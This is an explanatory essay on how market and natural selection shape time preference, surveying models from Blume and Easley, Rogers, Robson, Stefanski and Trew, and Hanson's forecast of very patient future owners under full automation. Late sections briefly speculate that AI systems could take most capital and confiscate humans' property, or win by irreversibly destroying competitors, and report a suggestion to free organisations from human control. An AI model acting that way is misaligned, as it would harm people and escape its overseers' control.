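In the standard formula, θ measures both how much people dislike risk and how reluctant they are to let consumption vary from year to year. Economists separate the two with recursive preferences, which use one number for risk aversion and another, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, for how readily people postpone consumption when the return rises.

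With this separation, traders with accurate beliefs no longer always win. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, studied two types of investor who have the same preferences, including the same patience, but disagree about economic growth. For many plausible parameter values, the less accurate type dominates or both survive. An agent can avoid extinction either by holding a portfolio with high logarithmic returns or by saving a lot, so an investor with inaccurate beliefs can "outsave" extinction (Borovička 2013, a draft of the same paper).

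The following examples use formulas from QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, an online lecture about the paper. In both, total consumption fluctuates by 2 per cent a year, risk aversion is 10 and the elasticity is 1.5. An optimist who overestimates annual growth by 0.2 percentage points drives out an investor who estimates it correctly. The optimist holds more of the risky asset, so he earns more of the premium for bearing risk, and he also saves more because he expects higher returns. If he overestimates growth by one percentage point, both investors survive.

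The larger error lets the accurate investor survive because prices reflect the optimist's beliefs whenever he is rich. She thinks those prices are badly wrong, expects a high return from betting against them, and saves enough to recover. When she is rich, the optimist has the same incentive to save. Both can survive only if risk aversion is greater than 1 divided by the elasticity. If risk aversion is smaller than that, which investor takes over may depend on luck. In the standard formula, risk aversion equals 1 divided by the elasticity, the effects of saving and investment offset each other, and the more accurate investor wins.

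### A crowd with fixed beliefs

Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, found that accurate traders can also lose in a market with a continuum of traders, enough to hold every possible view of the odds. His example uses an urn that starts with one red and one white ball. In each period someone draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. Skilled traders can look into the urn, so they always know the odds. Each unskilled trader is sure that the chance of red never changes, but together they hold every possible belief about its value.

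As a group, the unskilled traders bet as if they knew the true process, because averaging their fixed beliefs about the chance of red gives exactly the urn's probabilities. If θ is below 1, they also save more, because each expects a high return in the cases he thinks likely, and the skilled group vanishes. Within the unskilled group, the wealth goes to those whose fixed belief matches the frequency of red that actually occurs, which they could not have known in advance.

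The effect is much weaker than that of a difference in patience. With θ = ½, the skilled group's consumption relative to the unskilled group's falls roughly in proportion to 1/√t, so each tenfold fall takes about 100 times as long as the one before. Even a small advantage in patience would eventually outweigh this effect, as it outweighs slow learning.

These cases all involve saving that a trader's ρ does not explain. In *Survival in speculative markets*, Dindo (2019) therefore analyses survival using effective discount factors, which he derives from how agents actually distribute consumption over time. An optimist may have the same ρ as her rivals but a higher effective discount factor.

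### Saving without patience

Some people save because they enjoy owning wealth, or the power and rank that come with it. Suppose a saver's yearly utility is log c + κ log W, where c is her consumption, W is her wealth and κ is how much she cares about owning it. If she has no wages, her best plan is to spend the fraction ρ/(1 + κ) of her wealth each year, where ρ is the rate at which she discounts future utility. With ρ = 3% and κ = 2, she spends 1% a year, the same as a more patient person who has ρ = 1% and cares only about consumption. Yet she still discounts the enjoyment of a dinner next year at 3%.

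| Owner | ρ | Other influences on spending | Share of wealth spent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient consumer | 1% | None | 1% |
| Lover of wealth | 3% | Values wealth for itself (κ = 2) | 1% |
| Mortal parent | 1% | 2% yearly risk of death; cares about heirs as about herself | 1% |
| Mortal without heirs | 1% | 2% yearly risk of death | 3% |
| Trust | None | Founder's charter limits payments to 1% | 1% |

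The four who spend 1 per cent grow rich equally fast if they earn the same return. The parent and the person without heirs have the same ρ, but the parent's concern for her heirs cancels the effect of her own risk of dying. Her family keeps its advantage only if the heirs also spend 1 per cent.

A trust can avoid that problem if its charter binds later trustees. The trust would still outgrow a fully rational consumer with ρ = 2% and logarithmic utility even if all its trustees were impatient and wanted to spend the money, and even if its founder wanted to build a monument to himself rather than benefit the distant future.

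Blume and Easley compare rules for saving and investing to phenotypes, the characteristics an organism actually shows. Natural selection acts on phenotypes rather than directly on genes, and markets likewise act on behaviour. In a similar example, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found that firms that maximize the expected discounted value of their dividends almost surely fail in finite time, while firms that follow other rules have a chance of lasting indefinitely. If new firms are varied enough, nearly all surviving old firms will be ones that never maximized profits.

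The owners of most wealth in the far future may therefore be hoarders, rivals for status, devoted parents or institutions whose rules forbid spending.

### Beyond equal weight for all times

Competition that favours ever lower ρ need not stop at ρ = 0, where owners give equal weight to all times, because zero has no special role in the index ρ + θg. Suppose Clara joins Anna and Ben in the economy growing at 2 per cent. She has θ = 3 and ρ = −3%, so she gives each year's utility about 3 per cent more weight than the previous year's. Her score is 3 per cent, which beats Ben's 4 and Anna's 6.

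Clara's lifetime utility is finite even though she gives later years more weight. In this formula, lifetime utility is finite as long as an agent's score, ρ + θg, is greater than g, and hers is greater by one percentage point. Once she owns nearly everything, she spends a fraction ρ + θg − g of her wealth each year, or 1 per cent. The closer an owner's score is to g, the smaller that fraction is. With logarithmic utility, the score equals g exactly when ρ = 0, which may be why equal weight for all times looks like a natural stopping point.

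The published theorems do not cover Clara, so the conclusion that selection would continue past ρ = 0 is an inference. Blume and Easley assume that β lies strictly between 0 and 1. Hayashi's model of households that invest in patience assumes a minimum discount rate above zero. He considers some discounting natural, and without a minimum a household might become patient without limit and make its lifetime utility infinite. Neither assumption describes anything in a market that would stop an owner from saving more.

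The inference is also about wealth, but the theorems define survival by share of consumption. A trust that reinvested everything would count as having vanished, even if it owned the whole economy.

Selection can continue past ρ = 0 only if some owners already save more than an agent who weights all times equally would, and if their successors or charters preserve the habit. Their property must also be safe from taxation, confiscation and trustees who evade the rules. Finally, they need investments that yield a net return. In an economy without growth, capital can become so plentiful that an extra unit earns only enough to replace its own wear. Even an owner who spends nothing then can't grow richer by reinvesting, so competition does little to favour one extreme saver over another.

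## How biology and culture set human impatience

Natural selection favours whatever multiplies fastest, as the capital market does, but it need not have produced people with a ρ near zero, because families grow in a more complicated way than fortunes. A pound reinvested today becomes part of next year's capital under the same saving rule, so Hanson's *Evolved Preferences* describes the competition among investors in Blume and Easley's work as selection by asexual reproduction. People age and die, a child born early can have children before a later sibling grows up, and each child inherits only half of each parent's genes. These facts all affect how much patience helps a lineage grow.

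### Families that copy themselves exactly

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, modelled how preferences are selected in an environment that can support only a limited population. Children in the model are genetically identical to their parents. The preferences with the greatest biological fitness survive, and they lead people to save according to what economists call the golden rule.

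Suppose that a family has capital k per member, which produces f(k) after replacing whatever wears out, and that the family grows at rate n. It must set aside nk to equip the newcomers, so each member can consume

c = f(k) − nk.

Consumption per head is highest when the return on capital, f′(k), equals the rate of population growth, n. A family that saves less than this requires leaves its descendants poorer, and one that saves more uses too much of its output to maintain its capital.

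In a stationary population (n = 0), the best-fed family keeps investing until an extra unit of capital produces only enough to replace its own wear. If a family's output per head is the cube root of its capital per head, and its capital loses 5 per cent of its value each year, it ends up consuming 3.5 per cent more per head with ρ = 0 than with ρ = 2%. If the extra food gave the more patient family 1 per cent more surviving children in each generation, it would outnumber a rival family that started at the same size by 145 to 1 after 500 generations, or about 15,000 years.

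Hansson and Stuart found that the selected agents act as if they maximized the undiscounted sum of well-being per head over present and future generations. This is temporal neutrality if the population is stationary, but if it is growing, each later person gets less weight because each generation's equal weight is divided among more people. If every generation is twice as large as the last, a child counts for half as much as a parent.

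### A child as half a copy

Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, added sexual reproduction. A mother aged 25 can use some food herself or invest it for her daughter to use at 25, a generation later, when the daughter can expect as many further children as her mother can now. But the daughter has only an even chance of inheriting any particular gene from her mother, so a gene for investing spreads only if the daughter receives more than twice what her mother gives up.

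If selection has run its course, people are indifferent when the return is exactly double. With T years to a generation and population growth of p a year, the interest rate i that leaves the mother indifferent is

i = (ln 2)/T + p.

Rogers used a generation of 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, and set p to zero because human numbers grew very slowly before the last few centuries. This gives a discount rate of 2.4 per cent a year. A benefit to a grandchild counts for a quarter as much as the same benefit to oneself, a benefit to a great-grandchild for an eighth, and a benefit to a single descendant 1,000 years away for about one part in 26 billion.

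When the investor herself receives the return, the halving does not apply, and Rogers's formula gives a discount rate on utility of zero. She may still value a later benefit less, because she will have fewer childbearing years left in which to use it. Rogers calculated the combined effect from birth and death records of populations that did not limit family size, such as nineteenth-century Mormons in Utah, assuming that the benefit goes to whichever relative can use it best. A woman of 20 should discount an improvement in survival by 5.9 per cent a year over the first five years, 5.0 per cent over the next five, and 1.2 and 0.7 per cent over the two five-year periods after that. A benefit that arrives when she is 40 is therefore worth 53 per cent as much to her as the same benefit at 20. For delays of more than 50 years, the rate is about 2 per cent a year at any age.

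Rogers's figures hardly changed between life expectancies of 20 and 80 years, because a stationary population with many deaths must also have many births. He also found that people whose discount rate falls with delay need not abandon their plans. In his model, the rate depends almost entirely on a woman's age when the benefit arrives, so her preference between two dated benefits stays the same as they approach.

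### Why the 2 per cent does not follow

In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, a comment with the same title as Rogers's paper, Robson and Szentes (2008) accept that relatedness matters but not that it determines the interest rate. A mother of 20 who saves for her newborn to use at 20 needs her money to double in 20 years, which takes 3.5 per cent a year. A mother of 30 who saves for her newborn to use at 30 needs it to double in 30 years, which takes only 2.3 per cent. One market rate cannot leave both mothers indifferent, so most mothers will either make no transfer of this kind or transfer as much as they can.

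Other transfers then determine the return. In Robson and Szentes's example, parents give food to their newborns, who store it and eat it while still younger than their parents are now. Rogers's transfer between people of equal age is zero. The return parents require depends on how much an extra meal improves survival at each age. This does not imply any particular interest rate, even if the population is stationary.

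They also object to how Rogers measured a child's biological value. He counted the future births a person of a given age can expect, as though all children of that age had the same prospects. A child who receives more is more likely to survive, and ignoring this makes parents in the example save too little. The formula for i also omits the risk that the child dies before the money arrives. Rogers's longer calculation allows for deaths and still gives about 2 per cent for long delays, but it uses the same measure of biological value.

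Sexual reproduction may even make people more patient. In *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012) modelled parents who divide their resources between their own survival and their newborns. Because a newborn carries only half of a parent's genes, parents keep more for themselves and live longer. They are then more likely to be alive to use next year's resources, so it is worth caring more about next year. The halving does not directly affect how parents weigh this year against next, since a child born in either year carries half of their genes.

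### Mortality plus growth

Robson and colleagues also give a simpler example without sex. An animal can breed at age one and, if it survives the interval, again at age two. It survives with probability p (a probability here, no longer Rogers's growth rate). It has a fixed stock of food, F, and spending x of it at either age produces u(x) young, with each further unit adding fewer. If the population multiplies by λ each period, then

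λ² = λu(x) + p·u(F − x).

The x that makes λ as large as possible also maximizes

u(x) + (p/λ)·u(F − x).

Selection favours an animal that multiplies the value of its later young by p/λ, where p is its chance of surviving to the next period and λ is the factor by which the population grows each period. This amounts to discounting later young at the mortality rate plus the population growth rate. Later young are worth less because the animal may not live to have them, and because offspring born now can have offspring of their own by the next period.

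Suppose u is proportional to the square root of the food and p is 0.9. In a stationary population, the animal should use 55 per cent of its food at age one. If food is so plentiful that the population grows by half each period, it should use 74 per cent, although its chance of surviving is unchanged.

In a growing population, selection favours ρ > 0, even among creatures that never die and copy themselves exactly. Animals that discount their later young have the most descendants, even in the distant future, because offspring born earlier start reproducing sooner.

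Neither part of this rate is pure time preference, since one is a risk and the other is a return. But selection acts on behaviour, and an animal that wants things sooner may do as well as one that calculates the risk and return. Its impatience can then persist after the conditions that made it useful have changed. A woman who expects to live to 90 and have two children whatever happens may still feel an urgency that suited an ancestor with far worse prospects.

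But the predicted discount rate looks too low. Robson and colleagues cite yearly death rates among hunter-gatherers of 1 per cent at age 10 and 4 per cent at age 60, and average population growth over the last 1.8 million years was barely above zero. Collins notes in *Impatience and aggregate risk* that empirical studies find people discounting at 10 per cent a year or more. The biologist R. A. Fisher, whom Collins quotes in *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*, had already remarked that populations grow much more slowly than money earning interest.

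Shared dangers could explain some of the difference. Robson and Samuelson (2009) showed in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* that when risks strike individuals separately, selection favours a discount rate equal to mortality plus population growth. If survival rates rise and fall for everyone together, as they might in a drought, the favoured rate is higher than that sum, and discounting may no longer be steady.

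Age could explain more of human impatience. Robson and colleagues argue that young adults discount resources faster than mortality and growth would justify because their resources are still increasing. Food given to a baby does more good this year, when there is little to spare, than next year. The same reasoning implies that older adults, whose output is falling, are more patient than those factors would justify. Chu, Chien and Lee (2010), in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, instead predict that impatience is U-shaped over life, so the models differ on older adults.

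### Saving alone and saving together

Robson and Szentes (2014), in *A Biological Theory of Social Discounting*, modelled an economy with private capital, such as a parent's savings for a child, and public capital, such as a drained marsh that benefits all of a group's children. They assumed that selection among individuals shapes private saving, and that selection among groups, some of which outgrow others, shapes collective decisions about public capital. In equilibrium, private capital earns at least 2 to 3 percentage points more than public capital, so people accept a lower return when they decide together than when they decide alone.

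Over a century, a gap of 2 points compounds to a factor of 7, and a gap of 3 points to a factor of 19. A person who would give up £1 only if a descendant gained at least £100 might therefore vote for a public scheme that returned £5 to £14 per pound.

Relatedness may explain much of this gap, since it halves with each generation, and halving a value every 29 years means discounting it at 2.4 per cent a year. This discount applies only to a benefit that a single descendant receives. In a stationary population, a person has on average two children, who each carry half of that person's genes, and four grandchildren, who each carry a quarter. These shares add up to one in each generation, so a benefit that reaches all the descendants in a generation is not discounted for relatedness.

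The result holds only if groups competed hard enough for selection among them to matter, which is an assumption of the model. The 2012 model could even reverse the conclusion. If sexual reproduction leads individuals to keep too much for their own later years, a community that corrected this would discount the future faster than its members do.

### Whether patience pays and spreads

The models assume that people differ in patience and that the difference affects how they fare. In *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020) measured how a large sample of middle-aged Danes discounted the future in experiments with real payoffs, and matched the results to official wealth records. The more patient people ranked higher in the wealth distribution. The association was stable over time and remained large after the researchers controlled for education, income, school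 grades, initial wealth, parental wealth, access to credit and attitudes to risk.

The association between patience and wealth also appears with a survey measure of patience taken three decades earlier, when the respondents were about 20, according to a summary by the University of Copenhagen (2019). This counts against the explanation that wealth makes people patient. Epper and colleagues conclude that saving behaviour partly causes the association. These findings are good evidence that patience makes people wealthier within a lifetime, which the first step of the market theorems requires. They do not show whether the advantage lasts beyond one generation.

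Patience spreads through a population only if patient people also have more surviving children and pass the trait on. Stefanski and Trew (2023), in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, argue that this has happened since the Middle Ages and explains most of a long fall in interest rates. The global real rate fell from 11 or 12 per cent in the fourteenth century to 2 or 3 per cent today, and the return on English land fell from about 10 per cent in the thirteenth century to 1 or 2 per cent.

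In their model, children are partly a form of saving, so patient parents have more of them. Children inherit their parents' discount factor, and each generation the size of one family line relative to another is multiplied by the ratio of their discount factors. Suppose one line has a discount factor of 0.25 per generation and another has 0.20, a difference of less than one percentage point in annual ρ. Over the 28 generations from 1300 to 2000, the first line grows about 500-fold relative to the second.

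Stefanski and Trew simulated 10,000 such lines and chose the starting mixture so that the spread of patience in 2000 would match modern experiments and surveys. The interest rate in the simulation fell by 9 percentage points, compared with nearly 11 in the historical record. When they gave everyone the same patience, the rate fell by less than 2 points.

Their formulas imply an average ρ of about 14 per cent a year in 1300 and still about 6 per cent in 2000. At that pace, the average weight on the next generation would not reach Rogers's one half until around the year 10,400. The highest weight that any line can have is 0.573, or a ρ of a little over 2 per cent. The model's utility function sets this limit, so it does not show that people could not become more patient.

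Nobody measured patience in 1300, so the starting mixture is inferred from the model, and running the selection process backwards from the present is bound to produce impatient ancestors. The model does match some data it was not fitted to. In English wills from 1585 to 1638, richer fathers left more surviving children, and the model's predicted numbers closely match those in the wills for bequests up to five times the median. But wealth could have kept those children alive whether or not their fathers were patient.

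There is less direct evidence on fertility. Stefanski and Trew used a German survey in which 17,452 adults rated their own patience from 0 to 10 in 2008. They then counted the children in these adults' households up to 2013. Among people aged 18 to 40, each extra point of patience went with 0.022 more children after controls for age, income and marital status. Someone one standard deviation more patient therefore had about 0.05 more children, against an average of 0.71 for the whole sample. In the model, a line that is one standard deviation more patient than average grows about 14 per cent faster per generation, which is probably at least twice the difference in the German data. Self-ratings are imprecise, which may hide part of the effect. But the study counted children living at home rather than completed families, and having children may itself make people more patient. Studies of families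 in Bangladesh and of women in Indian villages also found that more patient people had more children, though cause and effect are uncertain there too.

Whether patient people have more or fewer children matters more than the size of the difference. If they stay in education longer and have smaller families, selection will make each generation less patient than the last, even as patient people accumulate more of the wealth.

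The speed of selection also depends on how reliably children inherit patience. Studies in Denmark and Bangladesh find that patient parents tend to have patient children, though the resemblance is imperfect. Andolfatto and Redekop's model instead assumes that heirs' patience is independent of their parents'. Stefanski and Trew found that random differences between parent and child speed up selection as long as they are equally likely in either direction, because the unusually patient children have more descendants. Only a strong tendency to revert to the average would cancel this effect. Their model works equally well whether children inherit patience genetically or learn it through upbringing and imitation.

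Oded Galor and Ömer Özak (2016) looked further back, to early farming. A farmer who sows grain gives up a meal now for a harvest later, and the size of the harvest depends on the land. In their model, as Stefanski and Trew describe it, patience leads to better economic outcomes and so to more surviving children. Patience was a greater advantage where farming investment had higher returns, and Galor and Özak found this consistent with evidence from pre-industrial societies. Hansson and Stuart had also concluded that selection would favor different saving habits in different environments. If so, human biology does not fix a single rate of impatience for all times and places.

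### Why institutions have not saved more

An impatient heir can spend what a family has saved, but churches, cities and universities can last for centuries. In his Overcoming Bias post *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson asks why such groups have not turned small early investments into a large share of the world's wealth. Financial returns have long been well above the rate of economic growth, so the share held by any group that reinvested its income should have grown steadily.

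If an institution had owned a ten-thousandth as much as the rest of the world in 1500, and its wealth had grown 2 per cent a year faster than everyone else's, it would have owned as much as the rest of the world by about 1965. Institutions seem to have had the chance to grow this way long before 1500. The historical rates that Stefanski and Trew collected include a yield of 15 per cent on temple endowments in tenth-century South India. Money that compounds at that rate doubles about every five years, but no temple came to own most of Asia's wealth.

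Hanson takes the gap between returns and growth as strong evidence that people discount the future directly, but the Ramsey equation implies that in a growing economy even a saver with ρ = 0 requires a return above the growth rate if her θ is greater than 1. High yields may also have compensated owners for the risk of theft, default or confiscation. The puzzle remains for institutions that want influence for its own sake, since their reason to save does not weaken as the world grows richer.

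Hanson offers three explanations. The first is that genes still control how far ahead people look, even though culture now changes much faster than genes. He relies on Rogers's halving, and notes that a factor of two per generation roughly matches actual returns. Robson and Szentes's criticism undermines that step. The historical record also fits it poorly, because Rogers expected the interest rate to stay near 2 per cent, but it was several times higher in the fourteenth century. A reader of the post objected that ageing explains most discounting without relatedness, since people have little biological reason to provide for an old age in which they will have no more children. That may be true of individuals, but it need not apply to institutions, which do not have to age.

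The second explanation is that humans plan badly for the long term, and that successful groups learned not to trust them to do it. Hanson points out that 8 per cent of world output goes into projects costing over a billion dollars each, which tend to run late and over budget and usually lose money. A large fund also tempts its managers. On this account, groups have put their effort into winning converts, raising children, gaining prestige and fighting wars because managers find it harder to steal or squander the gains. This fits what groups do and do not invest in, without requiring anybody to have a high ρ.

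Hanson leans towards a third explanation, that cultures are still learning. They have found ways to pursue distant goals in a few areas, such as religious teaching, but have no general method for making long-term plans or for holding assets safely until the plans mature. In most other matters, people still act on the shorter time horizons they inherited. On this view, the high returns have gone unexploited because no one has found a trustworthy way to exploit them, and an institution that found one would face few rivals.

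## The forecast that future agents will barely discount

If some owner finds a trustworthy way to save for centuries, competition should make that owner's habits more common, and Hanson has predicted a similar outcome since 1997. His mailing-list post *Evolved Preferences* compared a biological account of selection with a financial one. In the biological account, which Rogers derived but the post credits to Hansson and Stuart, selection favours discounting by half per generation. The financial account came from Blume and Easley's 1992 paper, which Hanson read as showing that selection favours investors with logarithmic utility, accurate beliefs and as little discounting as possible. He attributed the difference to sex, which makes a child only half a copy of each parent. As people found ways other than sex to exchange information, he expected the longer time horizon to prevail, producing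 "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians".

The forecast reminded one reader of the ancient, unhurried beings of science fiction. Hanson (1997) replied that the models predict agents that grow as fast as possible, which those beings do not, and that self-replicating machines would be a closer match. Patience here means reinvesting, so a patient agent may try to expand very quickly.

In 2003 Hanson dropped the biological argument and based his forecast on Blume and Easley's later theorem. He posted their abstract, including its warning that the conclusions may fail when markets are incomplete.

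In *Long Views Are Coming* (2018), Hanson is as interested in the ability to plan as in the desire to. Predators plan for part of a chase. After much cultural selection, farmers learned to plan for a year, keeping grain for the winter and seed for the spring. Organisations today can manage modest plans lasting a few years. Hanson expects competition to keep lengthening this horizon until the dominant actors care about the distant future and plan for it well, a date he is tempted to call "Long View Day". He doubts that longer lives would be enough, since immortals can also prioritise the short run. If ordinary humans cannot take long views, he suggests freeing some organisations from tight human control and letting selection favour those whose assets grow.

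A version of the argument does not rely on markets. People who care what happens in a century have a reason to raise more children who share their concerns, and to use their political influence on distant outcomes while their rivals use theirs to win this year. If each generation shapes the next, those who care most about the future should end up with the most influence over it. There is less evidence for this version, because the theorems concern trade and the German data on patience and fertility show a small effect at most.

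### What full automation would change

In December 2025, Trammell and Patel tied the forecast to a particular change in the economy. They start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They reject this as an account of the past. While production needs workers, extra capital adds little without extra workers to use it, just as a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands. Owners who accumulate capital therefore push its return down and wages up. Capital's share of income in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent.

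Machines that can do all the work would remove this check. Additional robots would not need additional workers, so they would stay useful as their number grew, and the share of income going to their owners would approach 100 per cent. Trammell and Patel allow that people might still work, even for very high wages, but those wages would be a tiny part of total income. In the earlier example of Becker's model, the 99 households that owned no capital accounted for 91 per cent of consumption because they earned wages, whereas under full automation the owner of the capital would account for nearly all of it.

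Automation would also leave owners with fewer ways to differ. Owners with the same budget could buy the same advice from AI systems, so investing talent would stop mattering. The remaining differences would be in how much owners start with, how much of it they spend, how closely their risk-taking follows the Kelly rule, and whether they can bind themselves and their heirs to the same course. Binding heirs matters because a family that spent its fortune could not rebuild it from wages. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more investment in "commitment technology", such as trusts that prevent heirs from spending quickly.

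The different versions of the forecast rest on much the same premises:

- Some owners have a ρ close to zero, or follow rules with the same effect.
- Their successors keep those preferences or rules.
- Their property stays safe.
- They can go on reinvesting at a worthwhile return.
- Nobody steps in to stop wealth from concentrating.
- All this lasts long enough for small differences to compound.

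### Owners with almost no impatience

People differ in patience, as the Danish data show. But selection can only spread patience that somebody already has, and human biology may not produce anyone with a ρ near zero. A trust that must spend slowly could have the same effect as such a person. Foundations in the United States generally have to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, but trusts face no such minimum.

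AI systems are another possibility, and researchers have begun to measure how language models choose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. *Utility Engineering* (2025) includes temporal discounting in a wider study of models' values, and finds those values coherent and more than a copy of biases in the training data. Later work gives reason to doubt this. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four, but switched when the earlier sum fell to 16 cents, which implies a discount rate between 1,600 and 4,700 per cent a year. It explained the switch as a common human pattern and mentioned hyperbolic discounting, so it may have been imitating people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the premium for waiting, and most models did not respond in the consistent way that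 any normal discounter would. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) lists stability across contexts among the checks to make before describing a model's discounting. Even a stable result would be very weak evidence about the long run, because these models choose between sums they will never receive and their developers can retrain them. Market selection would act on the spending rules of whatever systems managed fortunes, and an owner could give a patient rule to a model that sounds impatient.

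### Keeping the trait

Hanson's 1997 forecast depended on exact copying, and McCluskey (1997), in *Re: Evolved Preferences*, doubted that copying would prevail. He pointed out that DNA could always reproduce asexually, yet evolution produced sex, which requires more resources, because it leads to better adaptation. He also wondered whether someone who had already made a thousand copies of himself would value another copy more than a second unique child. Even a trillion copies might have no influence on society if their maker kept most of them isolated for experiments.

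Hanson (1997) answered that two things had changed. First, until recently, organisms had almost nothing to invest in except children, so the advantage exact copies have in long-term investment had never mattered. Second, sex used to be the only effective way to pass on improvements, but humans now exchange ideas, and AI systems or uploads (software copies of human minds) might buy and sell designs for their own components. This answer works if an agent can adopt a rival's design without adopting the rival's goals; otherwise, trade in designs would mix values much as sex mixes genes.

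Culture may pass on patience even less reliably than genes do. A sacrifice today helps a habit spread by imitation only if the people who benefit later still have the habit. Hanson remarked in the same thread that if the chance of this were 10 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a gene in a child, cultural selection would favour more impatience than genetic selection does. With Rogers's generation of 29 years, the discount rate would be about 8 per cent a year instead of 2.4.

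Selection for patience can succeed even when some successors are unreliable. Suppose a group of trusts grows 2 percentage points a year faster than other fortunes, but each decade one board of trustees in twenty abandons the founder's rule and starts to spend like everyone else. The group loses about half a point a year to these defections, so it still gains on other owners until its share settles at about three quarters of all wealth. If one board in five abandoned the rule each decade, the losses would exceed the 2-point advantage and the group's share would shrink towards zero.

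Governments can also abolish the legal arrangements that keep a fortune together. Fee tails, which forced heirs to pass on an estate undivided, lasted in most of the western world until legislators ended them one or two centuries ago.

An artificial agent might keep its goals forever without a charter, but building one that never changes may be expensive. Rivals whose goals drift could be simpler or quicker to adapt. If stable goals lowered a patient agent's annual growth rate by 2 percentage points, they would cancel the benefit of a ρ that is 2 points lower. An agent that can't reason about the distant future would probably compete poorly in the long run, but it could still win earlier by doing something irreversible, such as destroying its competitors.

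### Secure property, and whose

In *Dos Capital*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but he disputes the premises they leave unstated. These include that humans remain the main owners of capital, that they can still make sensible decisions about it when machines think far better than they do, and that everyone respects property claims of any size, even claims to galaxies. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, who compares relying on human property law against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

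Even if the law holds, the owners may not be human. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argued that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, that outsiders cannot easily buy a share of all of them, and that AI systems will know best which ones to buy. Humans' share of capital would then fall to roughly zero. Mowshowitz argues that AI systems will find it hard to trade and operate if they cannot own property, but will end up with most of it if they can. They might then eventually agree to respect one another's property and confiscate what humans have left.

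These objections weaken the claim that today's investors will have rich descendants more than the claim that future owners will be patient. AI owners could differ in how much they spend, and the thriftiest would outgrow the others. Patience loses its importance only if owners gain more by taking property than by saving. If every fortune faces the same risk of confiscation, the risk slows them all equally and patient owners stay ahead. But if the largest fortunes face the most danger, as they well might, growing large is no longer safe, and selection favours owners who can defend themselves or stay inconspicuous.

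### Races for what nobody owns yet

There may be nobody to enforce property rights beyond the settled world. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled colonists who send small craft, called seeds, from star to star. Whoever reaches an unoccupied star first gets it. After enough generations, the colonists at the leading edge descend from whoever moved fastest, whatever else their ancestors wanted. They use up a star's resources to launch many seeds, and on average only one of those seeds survives to found a new colony.

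In Hanson's later account, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), these colonists spend almost nothing on luxuries. They grow as fast as they can at each oasis (a star or other concentration of resources), "neglecting long-term consequences for the oasis after seeds have gone".

The agents in the 1998 model have "infinite patience" for some investments but discount others. Once the wave of colonization has settled into a steady shape, the value of a colony depends only on how far it is from the moving front. A benefit that keeps up with the front is therefore worth as much in a million years as it is today, while one that stays in place loses value as the front moves away. If the front moves at half the speed of light, and being one light-year closer to it makes a colony 1 per cent more valuable, a benefit that stays in place loses half a per cent of its value each year.

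So the race favors agents that care about the distant future, provided they act on that concern by expanding at the frontier rather than saving resources at home. Any patient agent would have a reason to join, even one that wanted the stars only for some peaceful purpose later, because unclaimed resources go to whoever arrives first.

In another reply to Hanson's original post, the futurist Anders Sandberg (1997) thought that both kinds of agent might survive in different places. Selection would favour fast growth near the edge. In the old, crowded core, it would favour "the careful Bayesians", who have limited resources and undertake enormous engineering projects to secure their long-term future. Hanson's model leaves less room for such a core, because few colonists stay far behind the front and those who do are in a hurry to catch up.

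A race selects more strongly for speed when it has more stages. Suppose colonists cross 100,000 light-years in 10,000 hops of a century each. A lineage that takes 1 per cent longer over every hop arrives 10,000 years, or 100 hops, behind the leaders and finds the best places occupied. *Space races* points out that if settlers instead travel very long distances at a time, there are few generations, and competition between settlers may lead to different strategies.

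The race also requires that nobody can restrain the competitors. Hanson notes that a strong, stable government could prevent it by holding all colonists to one set of goals, but only if it acted early. While the economy near Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, richer and more advanced forces could set out later and overrun colonists who broke away. Once growth and innovation slow, the limit on travel speed means that the further anyone falls behind a fast-moving frontier, the harder it becomes to influence what happens there. Hanson claims only that there is at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants well.

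### Returns that last

Reinvesting is worthwhile only while another machine earns more than it costs to own. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), an article by the economist Brian Albrecht for his newsletter Economic Forces, applies this to Trammell and Patel's scenario. Unless machines become perfect substitutes for workers, labour's share of income falls to zero only if capital grows without limit. For that to happen, the return on the next machine must exceed depreciation plus the return savers require for waiting, however much capital already exists. The rapid progress that helps machines replace workers also makes last year's machines obsolete. If hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers require 3 per cent, the return on new machines must stay above 33 per cent for ever. If it falls below that at any stock of capital, however large, accumulation stops there. Capital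 might then receive 70 or 80 per cent of income, and workers would receive the rest.

This matters a great deal to workers, but it does not stop selection for patience. Albrecht's savers all require the same 3 per cent. If one owner had ρ = 0, she would accept a return of 30 per cent and keep buying machines after the others had begun to run theirs down. Eventually, as in Becker's model, she would own all the capital and the others would live on their wages.

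Natural resources may eventually limit growth too. Their owners receive around 5 per cent of world income today. Trammell and Patel think this share could stay low for a long time, though it would presumably rise towards 100 per cent once solar panels and robot factories filled the world. Income from land would not protect the impatient as wages do in Becker's model, because a landowner can sell the land, while a worker who cannot borrow cannot spend her future wages in advance.

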